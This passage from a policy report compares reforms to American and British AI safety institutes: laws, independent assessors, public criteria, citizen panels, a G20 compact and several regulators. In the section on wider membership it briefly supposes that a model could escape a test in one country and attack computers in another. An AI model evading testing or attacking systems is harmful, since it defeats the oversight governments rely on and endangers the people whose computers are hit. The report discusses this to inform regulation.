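Reformers have proposed several remedies, and the table below rates how far each would satisfy people who hold each of the three views of the institutes. "Narrow testing" is the view that governments need their own testers with a short list of dangers. "Wider agenda" is the view that too few people drew up that list. "Security first" is the view that national security and advantage should come ahead of other aims.

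| Remedy | Narrow testing | Wider agenda | Security first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the US centre into law | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| A British legal duty to test before release | Divided | Partly | Divided |
| A British AI bill on rights, with a new regulator | Yes, if the institute stays separate | Yes | No |
| Independent assessors | Yes | Only if they also study AI in use | Yes, if they have security clearance |
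| Published criteria | Yes | Partly | Only for what isn't secret |
| Public participation | Partly | Yes | No |
| Wider international membership | Partly | Yes | Not if it includes rivals |
| Several bodies with different remits | Yes | Yes, if the others have money and access | Yes |

### A basis in law

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A statute would make it harder for one official to abolish or redirect the centre, but it could also fix today's short list of dangers in place for years. Congress would also have to provide the money separately, because authorising funds does not release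 them.

British proposals go further. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its summary concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and hardly discusses hackers or rogue models. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses and stop developers from passing liability to the organisations that use their systems.

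The government answered on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that there is no timetable for a bill. The government's answer is a little unsatisfying, because the committee had already found that no single body coordinates the existing regulators, which leaves some people who are harmed with no way to get redress.

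In December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a stronger reason for caution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he thought a legal duty to test frontier models before release would be counter-productive, since Britain might lose access to the most advanced ones. Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. The events of September make this fear credible, though a request from the White House interrupted access then, and Britain had no such law.

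Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee wants legal powers to access models and halt their deployment. The power to halt deployment would partly satisfy campaigners who want AI development to stop, although it could not be used against a laboratory in California.

Reynolds's argument is strongest against compulsory testing of unreleased models and weaker against the human rights committee's proposals. A rule about profiling prisoners would mostly bind British public bodies, so it would give an American developer little reason to withhold its newest model. Making developers liable for harm would give them somewhat more reason.

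A bill would also force ministers to say which risks they mean, because Parliament cannot write a legal duty without defining the harm. The government has struggled to agree on which risks it means, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Without that agreement, an institute can still test what it already knows how to test.

### Outside assessors and public criteria

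To avoid having one agency both set and apply the standard, the Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessors from research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services. The extra step would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

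This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would be less effective at exposing shared assumptions, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. They would be independent of the companies but not of the national security officials whose judgement they were checking. They would also examine only cyber capabilities, so people who want a wider agenda would gain very little.

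The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital group or a small water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the rule it thought officials had misread. The best argument against publication is that it tells attackers which organisations get early access to powerful models. Publishing the criteria without a list of the partners would reduce that danger. Testers could similarly publish how they choose subjects and what counts as a pass while keeping the questions secret, much as an examination board does.

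### Public participation

A government could ask a randomly selected panel to review its institute's priorities each year and require ministers to answer the panel's recommendations. The argument for this is that experts alone should not decide how to weigh one harm against another.

But panels have serious limits. Members could not see classified evidence, which is especially important for the dangers at the top of the list. The organisers choose the speakers and the questions, so they can easily steer a panel without meaning to. A panel also speaks for people who never agreed to it, as the fishermen's delegates did in Brittany. If a few dozen citizens endorsed an institute's list, that would not bind everyone else, but ministers might be tempted to talk as if it did.

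Participation is therefore more useful for adding subjects than for approving a finished list. If a panel asked for work on chatbots and loneliness and the institute refused, the institute would at least have to give a reason. The documents behind the present lists rarely contain reasons for leaving a subject out.

### More countries

Burnham wants the G20, whose members include China, India, Brazil and South Africa, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit. The G20 would represent the Global South far better than the institutes' network does. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good.

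However, the British institute will first publish details of the proposed standards for the others to discuss. Whoever writes the first draft usually sets the agenda, so the compact could spread the existing list to more countries without giving them much say in it. Britain has also offered to share the institute's expertise, which helps governments that have no testers but might make them dependent on British methods. Regional institutes, a possibility discussed at the workshop that Ziosi and colleagues summarise, would let several poorer countries choose which dangers to test for and share the cost.

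Wider membership makes agreement harder. China's standards for AI cover political content, and the American centre has instructions to support US dominance of international standards. A compact that all members could sign might do little to define which models are too dangerous. It could still be worthwhile if it required governments to tell one another about serious incidents, because a model that escapes a test in one country can attack computers in another.

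### Several bodies with different lists

A government can let several bodies define risk for different purposes instead of widening one institute's remit. A security institute would keep testing AI for weapons and hacking risks, an equality regulator would examine discrimination, and a labour ministry would track effects on jobs. No single body would then be the only route to getting a harm recognised, and no technical team would have to become expert in everything. People holding any of the three views could probably accept this remedy more easily than the others, because the specialists keep their focus, the security agencies keep their secrets, and the critics get a body whose job is to examine the harms they care about.

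Giving several bodies equal status risks reproducing the arrangement Britain already has, which the human rights committee described as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no coordination. Formal equality would also mean little if only one of them saw models before release. The latest British budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, so money is available for dangers that ministers regard as urgent.

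Letting other regulators commission tests from the institute would be a practical improvement. The equality regulator could ask it to repeat the career-advice experiment on each major chatbot and publish the scores, but still decide for itself what is unfair. This would use the institute's access and skills without making its staff judges of discrimination, which Kyle objected to in 2025. Companies might respond by sharing less, particularly if a poor score could lead to a lawsuit. The regulator could avoid most of that problem by testing the public version on the day of release, but it would then find any unfairness only after people had started to use the chatbot.
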